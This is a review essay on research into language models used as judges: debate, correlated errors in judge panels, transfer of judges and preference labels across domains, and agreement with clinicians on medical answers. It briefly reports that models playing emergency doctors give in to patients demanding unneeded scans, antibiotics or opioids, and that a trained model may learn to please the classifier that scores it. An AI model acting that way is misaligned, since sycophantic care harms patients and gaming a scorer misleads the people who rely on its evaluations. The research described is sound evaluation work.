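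In one example, debaters compare two similar lists of ways to deal with stress. The first debater prefers the second list because it is more detailed. Another points out that the first list is more concise and asks whether the extra detail makes the second more helpful. A third calls the lists equally good. After another round the verdict is a tie, and the human annotators also judged it a tie.

The measured gains from debate are small. On 80 questions where people had compared answers by GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy as a judge from 53.8% to 60.0%, and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8%. GPT-3.5 got five more questions right and GPT-4 got two more, and either gain could be due to chance. When both debaters had the same role description, GPT-3.5 did no better than alone, and more rounds of discussion brought no clear improvement.

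Chan and colleagues also tested debate on replies in casual conversations. People had rated each reply for four qualities, and debate raised the average correlation between GPT-4's scores and those ratings from 0.66 to 0.68. The correlation improved for naturalness, coherence and how engaging the reply was. It fell from 0.77 to 0.72 for groundedness, the quality closest to factual accuracy, and in medical dialogue that loss would outweigh the gains.

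Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether debate makes judges more biased. A judge scored two answers, a critic responded, and the judge could revise its scores over three rounds, with its last verdict counting. They used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from CALM-Alignment, a set of pairs with human preference labels. They ran every comparison twice, once with the original prompt and once with a single change to it. They swapped the answers to test for position bias, lengthened the second answer without improving it to test for verbosity bias, and added a claim that most people preferred one of the answers to test for bandwagon bias. To test for what they call chain-of-thought bias, they had the models reason through the question before judging.

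The measure is consistency, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. These are the results on MT-Bench after one round of debate, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs as the judge:

| Critic | Order swapped | Answer lengthened | Majority claim | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Same model | 69.6% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 72.3% |
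| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.4% | 66.0% | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.1% | 60.6% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.4% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 64.4% |

Consistency fell with every critic and on every test, as well as for the other judges and on the second dataset. Two more rounds of debate did not restore it, and a larger judge model didn't help. DeepSeek-V3, debating with a copy of itself, dropped from 82.1% to 71.5% when the order was swapped.

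Debate may simply make verdicts more random. This explanation is simpler than Ma and colleagues' conclusion that debate amplifies bias, and it fits their results equally well. Their prompt encouraged the critic to disagree with whatever verdict the judge gave. Suppose every verdict is a choice between A and B, and debate reverses 8% of them at random. Consistency would then fall from 77% to 69%, even if the judge became no more biased towards the first or second answer. That is about the fall they found when the critic was the same model as the judge. The fall with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic would require a reversal rate of about 21%. Running each debate twice with an identical prompt would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

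Random verdicts are bad labels, so the finding is a reason for caution about debate either way. But consistency doesn't measure accuracy. A judge that always picks the shorter answer will keep all its verdicts when the order is swapped, and many of them will be wrong. A critic might also correct a judge's mistake in one run but not in the other, which would lower consistency while raising accuracy. The study didn't test self-preference, so it can't show whether a critic from another developer would stop a judge from favouring its own answer.

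The critic seems to be part of the problem. Ma and colleagues repeated the order test with a critic they had modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it. GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench then rose from 79.3% without debate to 83.1% after three rounds, whereas it had fallen to 64.8% when the critic was an ordinary copy of GPT-4o-mini.

Final judges, which write a new verdict after reading those of other judges, were more resistant. They were slightly less consistent overall than a single judge, typically by no more than two percentage points, and they did better when the order was swapped if they had more verdicts to read. On CALM-Alignment, GPT-4o-mini's consistency when the order was swapped rose from 79.3% on its own to 85.4% after it read four judges' verdicts. With only two verdicts, final judges were usually less consistent than single ones. The comparison doesn't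 show that debate would do worse with a neutral critic, because the judge in a debate faces a critic instructed to disagree, while a final judge reads independent opinions.

### Nine judges with the information of two

A majority vote corrects errors only if the judges make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors differed among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 questions had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

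Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same questions. The average was 0.391. The average judge was wrong on about 32 questions in 100. Two judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 10 questions if their errors were independent, and on about 19 with a correlation of 0.391.

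The number of effective votes translates this into panel size. Averaging n independent judges divides the variance of their errors by n. If k judges have an average correlation φ, averaging them multiplies the variance by (1 + (k − 1) × φ) / k instead. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five provide as much as about 1.95, and no number of judges with this correlation could provide more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. If the five judges that labelled the MTDEval dialogues are similarly correlated, their labels contain as much information as those of about two independent judges.

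Correlated errors made the panel much less accurate. Kohli simulated a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors, and it was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, and their unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Judges from different developers still made correlated errors. The correlation was about 0.39 across families, compared with 0.44 within a family. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

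Some of the correlation is expected, because some questions are harder for every judge. Kohli's simulation accounted for this by using separate error rates for questions with different levels of human agreement, and difficulty explained only a small part of the gap. Some of the errors may also be reasonable answers, because a judge is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with the majority, even if people split 55 to 45. Nine judges that share a defensible reading of such a question would all be marked wrong together. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes.

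Kohli repeated the test on preference labels, asking the judges to pick the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. The average correlation was 0.44, which gives 1.99 effective votes. The panel was right on 92.7% of pairs and its best member on 95.5%. So the result also holds for preferences when one answer is clearly better. RewardBench is weaker evidence about open-ended questions on which reasonable people differ, and Kohli notes that judges' errors may be more or less correlated there.

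These findings conflict less than they seem to with those of Verga and colleagues, who compared their panel mainly with GPT-4, a weak judge for their task, and whose panel also hardly improved on its best member. A panel is still a reasonable choice for someone who lacks the reference verdicts needed to find out which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel's 72.0% was an improvement over picking one of them at random.

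### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Developers often take agreement between judges as a sign that their labels are sound. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this on answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five model judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, rated each of 1,182 answers. The task quality rating covers checkable requirements, while the other two ratings depend more on opinion. The table shows average correlations.

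| Rating | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On linguistic acceptability and hallucinations, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Agreement among judges therefore doesn't show that they are as reliable as human raters. The judges came much closer to people on task quality, so the gap is largest where there is nothing to check an answer against.

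Larger panels agreed more closely with people, up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each panel's ratings with the average rating of two people, then did the same for a third person. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation rose from about 0.25 for one judge to 0.38 for all five, while the third person reached 0.43. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of judges gives about 0.40, so even a very large panel of such judges would fall slightly short of one more human rater. For hallucinations, the remaining gap is only about 0.01, which is too small to mean much because it is extrapolated from five judges. For task quality, two judges were enough to match the third person.

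The gap between judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with people was wider in a second dataset, of health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When 14 judges chose the better of two answers, kappa was 0.445 among the judges and only 0.128 between judges and people. The human labels came from a pool of 15 annotators whose individual ratings were not kept separate, so the annotators' agreement with each other can't be measured. Noisy human labels may explain part of the gap.

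Self-preference doesn't explain why people disagreed with the panel's labels. Two of the three models that wrote the health answers belonged to the same families as some of the judges, but those judges rated them no more favourably than other judges did. A developer could therefore remove every related judge from a panel like this and still get labels that people disagree with.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a preference that most model judges shared but people did not. The study placed the same advertisement at four points in the same chatbot answer, from before the first sentence to after the last, and had people compare the versions on six qualities, including helpfulness and overall preference. When nothing marked the text as an advert, people preferred it late in the answer but before the end. Seven of eight leading models preferred it at the very end, some of them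 strongly.

A vote can't correct a preference that seven of eight voters hold. The table shows how often each method predicted whether a person chose one version, the other or a tie.

| Method | Advert labelled | Advert not labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

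The small Qwen model was at first a worse judge than all eight leading models. After Ai and colleagues trained it on people's choices about other conversations in the same benchmark, it did better than all of them and their combined vote. The result shows that people's choices followed a pattern that could be learned from examples, and that combining the votes of eight models without this training didn't recover it. It doesn't show that the small model would be a good judge of anything else, because it was tested on the same preferences it had learned.

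### When judges disagree about what matters

Judges can agree on how two answers differ but disagree on which is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity, detail and correctness. Two judges picked the same overall winner 74.0% of the time. On the 11,524 most disputed pairs, that fell to 49.8%, but they still agreed 84.3% of the time about which answer had more of a given quality.

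One pair of answers recommended home workouts. Nineteen of the judges split 11 to 8 on which answer was better overall. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight rated the first more insightful, so the overall split came from how they weighted the two qualities.

The pattern is weaker for the qualities that matter most in medicine. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, so in some cases they disagreed about the facts as well as about how much each quality should count.

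When judges disagree about priorities, a majority vote reflects which priorities are more common on the panel, and replacing two or three judges could reverse the label. Cao and colleagues instead kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities and used labelled examples from each dataset to set the weight of each quality. Agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on average, and all 21 judges improved. In a test with four of the judges, 256 labelled examples per dataset were enough for gains of 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points. The reference labels were a mixture of human preferences, model preferences and benchmark answers, so the gain is not purely in agreement with people. But each judge was used on its own, which suggests that a few hundred examples of the desired labels can help more than adding another judge.

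A panel's vote split is also worth recording. If a dataset records only the winner, an 11–8 vote and a 19–0 vote produce the same preference label, although the panel was almost evenly divided in the first. Storing the vote shares would let developers train on them as probabilities, much as Bai and colleagues did with a single model's uncertainty. The shares would need adjusting first, because judges with correlated errors agree too often. Without adjustment, a unanimous vote in Kohli's experiment would have been treated as certain, although the panel was wrong about one time in eleven.

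## Do judges and preference labels transfer from one dataset to another?

On current evidence, judges and labels transfer better to new topics than to new ideas of what makes a good answer. That evidence comes from research on three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Does a judge stay accurate when it evaluates answers from a new dataset?
- Does a model trained on labels from one dataset give good answers on another?
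- Does a correction for a judge's errors, fitted on one dataset, also work on another?

A judge and its preference labels can differ in how well they transfer to a new dataset. For example, a judge might evaluate medical answers well, while a model trained on the judge's labels for general chat gives poor medical answers because the labels included no medical examples.

### A new topic or a new standard

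Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer. If experts prefer the longer answer in 75% of the pairs in one dataset, but experts in another field prefer it in 45% of pairs, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 45%, slightly worse than a coin flip.

This could happen even if the experts in both fields want the same thing, such as correct answers. A strong model may have written most of the long answers in one dataset, while a weak model padded its wrong answers in the other. It could also happen because the experts in the new field have a different standard and want short answers they can act on.

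If only the answers changed, a judge that checks facts would work on both datasets. If the standard changed, even a judge that applied the old standard perfectly would fail, and the developer would need new criteria or labels. The developer can test whether the standard changed by having the new experts judge some of the old pairs. If they mostly agree with the old labels, the standard is probably the same.

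Real benchmarks differ from one another by more than the ones in the example. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) measured how well length alone predicts human labels on eight benchmarks, and how accurate 50 open-weight judges were on each. They ran the judges on every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Average judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68% |
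| LLMBar (adversarial part) | 80% | 46% |
| RewardBench (easy part) | 77% | 82% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 70% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 62% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 55% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 61% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58% |

The length rule was fitted to each benchmark separately, so it can favour long answers on one and short answers on another. On LLMBar, whose creators chose pairs in which the more polished answer is the worse one, the shorter answer is correct 80% of the time, so the judge in the example would be right about 20% of the time.

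The same 50 judges averaged 82% on the easy part of RewardBench and 46% on LLMBar. Some of the variation comes from the labels, since people also disagree about many of these pairs. But six different judges ranked first across the eight benchmarks. A developer who picks a judge for its score on one benchmark may therefore pick the wrong one for another, although some of the leads were probably small.

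### One judge and experts in three fields

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct test of a judge across specialist fields. In its benchmark, a model receives the facts available before anyone has reached a conclusion, such as fragmented logs from a failing server, and proposes hypotheses worth investigating. A judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, then compares the hypotheses of two models. To check the judge, doctoral students and professionals made 1,500 comparisons in finance, social science and biomedicine.

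Zhong and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the experts' ranking of 16 models with the judge's. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. It was 0.97 in finance, 0.85 in social science and 0.53 in biomedicine. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, so the two rankings differed on the order of 2 pairs in finance, 9 in social science and 28 in biomedicine.

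The top four models in biomedicine were the same in the experts' ranking and the judge's, but the two rankings differed widely lower down. The experts ranked Qwen 3.6 Plus 6th, while the judge ranked it 15th. GPT-5.4 mini was 12th for the experts and 5th for the judge.

Zhong and colleagues don't establish why the judge did worse in biomedicine than in finance. It may understand finance better, but the experts' biomedical ranking may also be unreliable. Every biomedical win rate they report matches a simple fraction, such as 10 wins out of 11 or 1 out of 17, which suggests that experts compared each model only about 10 to 20 times in that field. With 12 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Seven of the 16 models had win rates between 37% and 58%, so their order could easily be wrong. The financial win rates seem to be based on more comparisons.

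A good ranking also doesn't guarantee good labels. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a second judge, the two judges' ratings of the models correlated at 0.92, but the judges agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons. Errors that cancel out in a ranking remain in a preference dataset, so even a judge with a tau of 0.97 could produce many wrong labels.

### Judges trained for one kind of comparison

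Developers can train a judge on labelled comparisons instead of prompting a general model. This can work well on data similar to the training data, as it did for the small Qwen model trained on people's choices about adverts.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that trained judges did very well on test data similar to their training data but had several limitations compared with GPT-4. One trained judge couldn't follow general instructions well enough for a planned comparison. This is a particular problem for transfer, because the simplest way to adapt a judge to a new standard is to put new criteria in the prompt. The study concluded that trained judges can't replace GPT-4 in general, because their training will never cover every domain. Newer trained judges may be more flexible.

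More recently, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on 3,349 human labels pooled from several benchmarks. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 71.5% on three of them but fell from 71.6% to 56.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety benchmark. An average over all the benchmarks would have shown only a modest decline. The training mostly taught the model to give verdicts in the required format. The loss on safety may be avoidable, because Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't tune the training settings, and a lighter form of training improved other judges' accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF in a separate test.

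### Models trained on labels from elsewhere

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested what happens to a model when its preference labels come from a different domain. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B in three settings:

- labels on summaries of Reddit posts, tested on news articles
- labels on answers to engineering questions, tested on cooking questions
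- labels on responses to requests about cybercrime, tested on requests about violence

They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with four other methods, including PPO and GRPO, two kinds of reinforcement learning that use a reward model. GPT-5 nano then compared each summary or answer with a human-written one, and an OpenAI moderation tool checked the responses for safety. These are Llama's win rates against the human-written summaries:

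| Training | Reddit posts | News | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Imitating example summaries of Reddit posts | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit labels | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| The same, then GRPO on Reddit labels | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| The same, then PPO on Reddit labels | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

All three methods did about equally well on news, but DPO did far better than the other two on Reddit posts, which left it with a large gap between the two datasets. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from this gap that DPO specialises too much in the domain of its labels, while GRPO avoids this. But the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points, probably because the news summaries were harder to beat, so DPO's gap of 32 points isn't strong evidence of specialisation.

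DPO added 30 points over imitation alone on Reddit posts and 22 on news, so most of the benefit of the Reddit labels carried over.

OLMo provides better evidence of specialisation. Its gap was under 3 points before training. DPO on Reddit labels widened it to 21 points when the imitation stage included both news and Reddit posts, and to 31 points when it included only news. Its win rate on news still rose from 39%, to 67% in the first case and 60% in the second.

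A small gap can also be misleading, because it can appear when training has had no effect. On cooking questions, Llama won 61.4% of comparisons without any training and 61.5% after training on engineering examples and labels, yet Karouzos and colleagues describe this task as largely unaffected by the change of domain.

The judge may also have missed some of the harm. When one user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, the model trained on engineering labels gave a long answer about dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. Karouzos and colleagues then told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for cooking, and the model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, which they attribute to its engineering style. But the win rate of a model that had only imitated cooking answers fell almost as much (from 64.9% to 61.5%), so the stricter prompt may have penalised more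 than an engineering style.

How well safety training on cybercrime transferred to violence depended heavily on the training method. Without training, OLMo responded safely to 48% of requests about violence. After training on cybercrime labels, this rose to 58% with DPO and 76% with KTO, a method that uses a good or bad label for each response instead of a comparison between two.

To check the judge, three people evaluated 60 pairs of answers each on engineering and cooking. They agreed with the judge 62–80% of the time, and with each other 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. After correction for chance, agreement with the judge was mostly low (kappas of 0.22 to 0.55). The annotators weren't required to have expertise in either field, so their agreement doesn't show that a cook would accept the judge's verdicts. The check also didn't cover summaries, where the changes were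 largest.

### Does it help to make labels in the new domain?

Karouzos and colleagues also created preference pairs for the new domain without human labels. Llama-3.3-70B wrote new summaries of the news articles, and the researchers labeled each one as better than the original human-written summary without having a judge compare the two. Training the smaller Llama model on these pairs with DPO raised its win rate on news to 78.5%.

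The improvement on news could have come from a better teacher, so the same 70B model was also used to write summaries of Reddit posts for training. Training on these summaries gave a win rate of 62.9% on news, compared with 58.1% for training on human labels for Reddit posts. Most of the improvement therefore came from having examples in the right domain. Training on a tenth of the news pairs worked nearly as well as training on all of them, with a win rate of 77.1%.

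The win rates probably overstate how good the summaries are. GPT-5 nano preferred the 70B model's summaries to the human ones in 96.5% of a sample of pairs, so a smaller model could win by copying their style. About 10% of the 70B model's summaries used stock phrases such as "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human ones. The comparison between Reddit and news pairs is less vulnerable to this problem, because the same model wrote the preferred summaries in both.

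### From biology to law and medicine

In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain the answers to multiple-choice questions from university courses. They made their preference labels automatically by combining two scores for each explanation. A small classifier estimated whether the explanation implied the correct answer, and a language model rated the explanation's quality. The table shows the classifier's average score before and after DPO on these labels.

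| Course | LLaMA-2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.23 | 0.39 → 0.44 |
| Medicine, year 1 | 0.09 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.30 → 0.39 |
| Medicine, year 2 | 0.23 → 0.39 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.16 → 0.39 |

Scores rose in seven of nine cases, which Bao and colleagues present as transfer to subjects that contributed no preference data. But they also report that Gemma's preference pairs came from all five courses in the study, including law and medicine, so Gemma's gains are not evidence of transfer.

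The other two models' gains are hard to interpret too, because the classifier that helped make the labels also measured the results. The models may have learned to write explanations that this classifier scores highly. An explanation can imply the correct option and still contain false medical claims, and no clinician checked the explanations for these.

A separate evaluation by GPT-4o-mini gave mixed results, which Bao and colleagues attribute partly to length bias. GPT-4o-mini preferred the original LLaMA model's explanations to those of an early DPO version in 69 of 100 comparisons, although the classifier gave the DPO version much higher scores. The original model took about three times as long to generate an explanation, so its explanations were probably much longer. They may also have been clearer, so a comparison that holds length constant would be needed to show how much length bias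 contributed.

GPT-4o-mini also preferred its own explanations to the trained Qwen model's in 95 of 100 comparisons. Bao and colleagues interpret this as further evidence of length bias. The result could equally reflect self-preference, or GPT-4o-mini may have written better explanations.

None of these studies tests whether a fixed set of multi-agent labels from general chat works for medical dialogue. Karouzos and colleagues started with human labels, and the labels in *RLearner-LLM* were for written explanations. A direct test would train one model on multi-agent labels for general chat and another on human labels for the same pairs, then have clinicians compare both models' replies in medical conversations. If both models did badly, the problem would be the lack of medical examples. If only the model trained on multi-agent labels did badly, the problem would be those labels.

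### Corrections that fail and corrections that work

In their main experiment, Mukherjee and Sitaram tried to correct judges without retraining them. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a judge's internal activations to predict which answer people preferred. On LLMBar, the judges' own verdicts were right 46% of the time, while the probes were right 85%.

The probes didn't transfer well. A probe fitted on LLMBar reduced accuracy by 29 points when applied to RewardBench 2. Mukherjee and Sitaram also left out each of the eight benchmarks in turn and tested a probe fitted on the others, which beat the judges' verdicts on only one benchmark. A version that pooled the training data differently gained about 3 points on unseen data, far less than the gain on LLMBar.

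Length is a likely reason for the failure. A probe fitted on LLMBar can do well by learning that shorter answers tend to win, but it will then make mistakes wherever longer answers are better. The probes had learned more than length, since they were still right 69% of the time on LLMBar after information about length and other surface features was removed. But a probe also has to weight each quality as people do, and those weights can differ between datasets.

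A correction for position bias transferred much better. Mukherjee and Sitaram identified the attention heads (parts of the network that pass information between words) that contributed most to position bias on one benchmark, and disabled them. This reduced the bias by 51% on other benchmarks, compared with about 3% when they disabled random heads.

This difference makes sense because the order of two answers never affects which one is better, so a correction for position bias has the same goal on every dataset. But longer answers may be better in one dataset and just padded in another. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the judges' length bias, the judges' agreement with human labels did not improve.

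### A scoring scheme that carried over

Judges can transfer well when the domains share a standard. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, studied 195 simulated conversations from one German university. Medical students talked to a patient worried about a tick bite or to a parent hesitant about vaccination, and student teachers talked to parents about school. Experts rated each student's overall performance from 1 to 5.

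Four small open-weight judges scored the transcripts, two of them on general qualities such as clarity and empathy. The other two scored qualities from the medical experts' instruments, such as whether the student acknowledges the other person's feelings. A statistical model then learned how to combine these scores to match the expert ratings of two groups of conversations, and predicted the ratings of the third group.

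Predictions made from the judges' scores alone had an average rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' ratings. That is a moderate correlation, but two experts who rated the same conversation gave exactly the same rating less than half the time. In the two medical groups, the predictions were closer to the experts' ratings than the simulated patients' or parents' ratings were.

Hallmen and André emphasise that a fuller version, which also used features such as tone of voice and smiling, did better when trained on the other groups (0.53) than on the group it was predicting (0.42). Much of this advantage disappeared when they scored both on the same conversations, and it was close to zero with the judges' scores alone. Still, training on other groups worked about as well as training on the group being predicted, which is a good result for transfer.

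The groups differed in topics and roles, but their conversations were judged by similar standards. The instruments came from different theories of counselling but covered many of the same techniques, including paraphrasing, active listening and offering support, and all of them ended in an overall rating. Transfer was slightly better between the teachers' conversations and the medical ones than between the two medical groups.

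One judge, Gemma 3 12B, also correlated better with the experts when it scored the qualities in the experts' instruments (0.42) than when it scored general qualities (0.32). Some of the increase may come from the larger number of questions. Adding the instruments' descriptions of each rating level made almost no difference, so the list of qualities seemed to matter more than the exact wording.

For preference labels, the closest equivalent is the method in *JudgeProfile*, which used the same list of qualities for each dataset but learned new weights. The counselling study supports this only indirectly, because its judges evaluated people and its conversations were all in German and from one university. Its method also worked better for ranking than for scoring. The fuller version's average prediction was 3.3 for conversations that experts rated 2 and 3.9 for those they rated 5, so many conversations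 that experts considered poor could meet a fixed pass mark.

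## Do judge labels match clinicians' in medical answers and dialogue?

When judges check an answer against a specific written criterion, or decide whether something happened in a conversation, they agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. They do much worse when they have to work out what an answer leaves out without being told what to look for. For the postpartum question, a judge should correctly identify whether answer A mentions talking therapy. Without a prompt, it may well miss that A never tells the reader when to get urgent help.

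Most preference labels come from a third kind of judgment, choosing the better of two answers. The evidence on whether judges match clinicians at this is mixed, and much of it comes from tests that make the judge look better or worse than it is.

### What a fair test needs

Clinicians often disagree about medical answers, so a judge's agreement with one clinician means little unless we know how often clinicians agree with each other. If two clinicians agree on 75% of answers, a judge that agrees with each of them 75% of the time does about as well as a third clinician would, but the same judge would be poor by that standard if the two agreed on 95%. A test therefore needs at least two clinicians to assess the same answers.

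The comparison must also use the same reference for the judge and the clinicians. Suppose each clinician gives the right verdict 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of them will agree 74.5% of the time (both right in 72.25% of cases and both wrong in 2.25%). If a committee establishes the right verdicts, a judge that is also right 85% of the time will match the committee in 85% of cases. Comparing 85% with 74.5% would make the judge look better than the clinicians, even though they are equally accurate.

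The judge and the clinicians should also do the same task. If one chooses between two answers while the other scores each separately, they may agree less even if they apply the same standard. Finally, the test should include the cases on which the clinicians disagreed, because leaving them out makes it easier for the judge. Few published tests meet all of these conditions.

### Checking criteria that clinicians wrote

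HealthBench includes one of the better tests of whether judges agree with physicians. For 3,671 of its conversations, two to five physicians decided whether an answer met each of several "consensus" criteria, drawn from a set of 34 that apply to many conversations. The usual measure of a judge's agreement with the physicians is macro F1. F1 combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that it finds. Macro F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met", so a judge can't score well by labeling every criterion "met".

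*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites the original results, in which macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. It scored 0.698 against individual physicians, who scored 0.672 against each other. The comparison is fair because the judge and the physicians applied the same criteria to the same answers and had the same kind of reference. It shows that a fairly small model can apply these criteria about as consistently as a physician, although the physicians' agreement with each other is not a very high standard.

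The result doesn't mean that Gemma's HealthBench scores are right, because the test leaves out the thousands of criteria that the main benchmark uses for particular conversations. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared graders on answers by GPT-oss-120B at its low reasoning setting. The table shows the model's scores out of 100. OpenAI published the scores given by GPT-4.1, while the other two graders scored a new set of answers.

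| Grader | Full benchmark | Hard conversations | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers, but the scores they gave on the full benchmark differ by more than nine points. By comparison, OpenAI's own score for the model rose by less than five points when the model's reasoning effort was raised from low to high. A fixed correction would not remove the disagreement between graders, because Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria and stricter on the consensus ones. Comparisons that use a single grader are less affected.

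*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, adapted 79 of the original consultations to Japan's health system and tested judges on specific criteria. Two physicians decided whether an answer met each criterion, and a further review settled their disagreements. Nine judge set-ups had macro F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851 against the final labels, while the physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

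All nine judges seem to beat the physicians, but as described above, the judges were compared with settled labels and the physicians with each other. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that settling the disagreements affects the comparison. The two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of the criteria that both assessed. If the review kept every verdict they agreed on and sided with one of them on the rest, the average physician matched the final labels on 75.6% plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or about 88%. The best judge's score of 0.851 corresponds to roughly 85%. This comparison favours the physicians, because the labels are partly their own verdicts. The best judges are probably close to a typical physician at this task, and there is no good evidence that they are better.

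### The right verdict on the wrong criterion

A judge can apply a criterion correctly and still give a bad label. Hisada and colleagues showed this by grading the same answers twice, once with machine-translated HealthBench criteria and once with criteria adapted for Japan. One consultation, originally from Brazil, was about acute chest pain. The translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers met it. The adapted criterion required Japan's number, 119, and 48 of the 54 answers met it. One answer by Claude Opus 5.5, which told the user to call 119 and not to drive, scored 0.51 with the translated criteria and 0.84 with the adapted ones.

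In consultations where the conversation was unchanged, verdicts flipped on 17.7% of reworded criteria. Some of that is noise, because 7.3% of verdicts flipped even when the criterion was identical. The ranking of the 18 models that wrote the answers changed much less. Kendall's tau between the two versions was 0.817, so about 14 of the 153 pairs of models swapped places. A developer looking only at the ranking would have little reason to suspect the criteria, but individual labels made with them could reward an answer that is worse for Japanese patients.

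More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected were already in HealthBench and weren't a matter of geography. One criterion deducted points for desirable first-aid instructions. In another case, one criterion gave 7 points for advice to stop a medication, while another deducted 10 for the same advice. Testing how accurately a judge applies criteria can't detect such mistakes.

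### Deciding what happened in a conversation

In dialogue, judges agreed most with clinicians on a question whose answer is visible in the transcript. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models playing an emergency doctor would give in to a patient who kept asking for care that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a low-risk headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or opioids for back pain. Another model played the patient for ten exchanges. Three judges (GPT-4o mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then voted on whether the doctor had given in, refused appropriately, refused inappropriately or avoided the issue.

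Two physicians independently categorised 95 of the conversations the panel had judged, using the same categories. On whether the doctor gave in, the physicians agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.936, and the panel agreed with them with kappas of 0.957 and 0.936. Both the physicians and the panel found that the doctor gave in nearly half the time, so the high agreement can't come from one verdict being much more common. But the decision is easy, because the patient asks repeatedly and the doctor either agrees to the request or doesn't.

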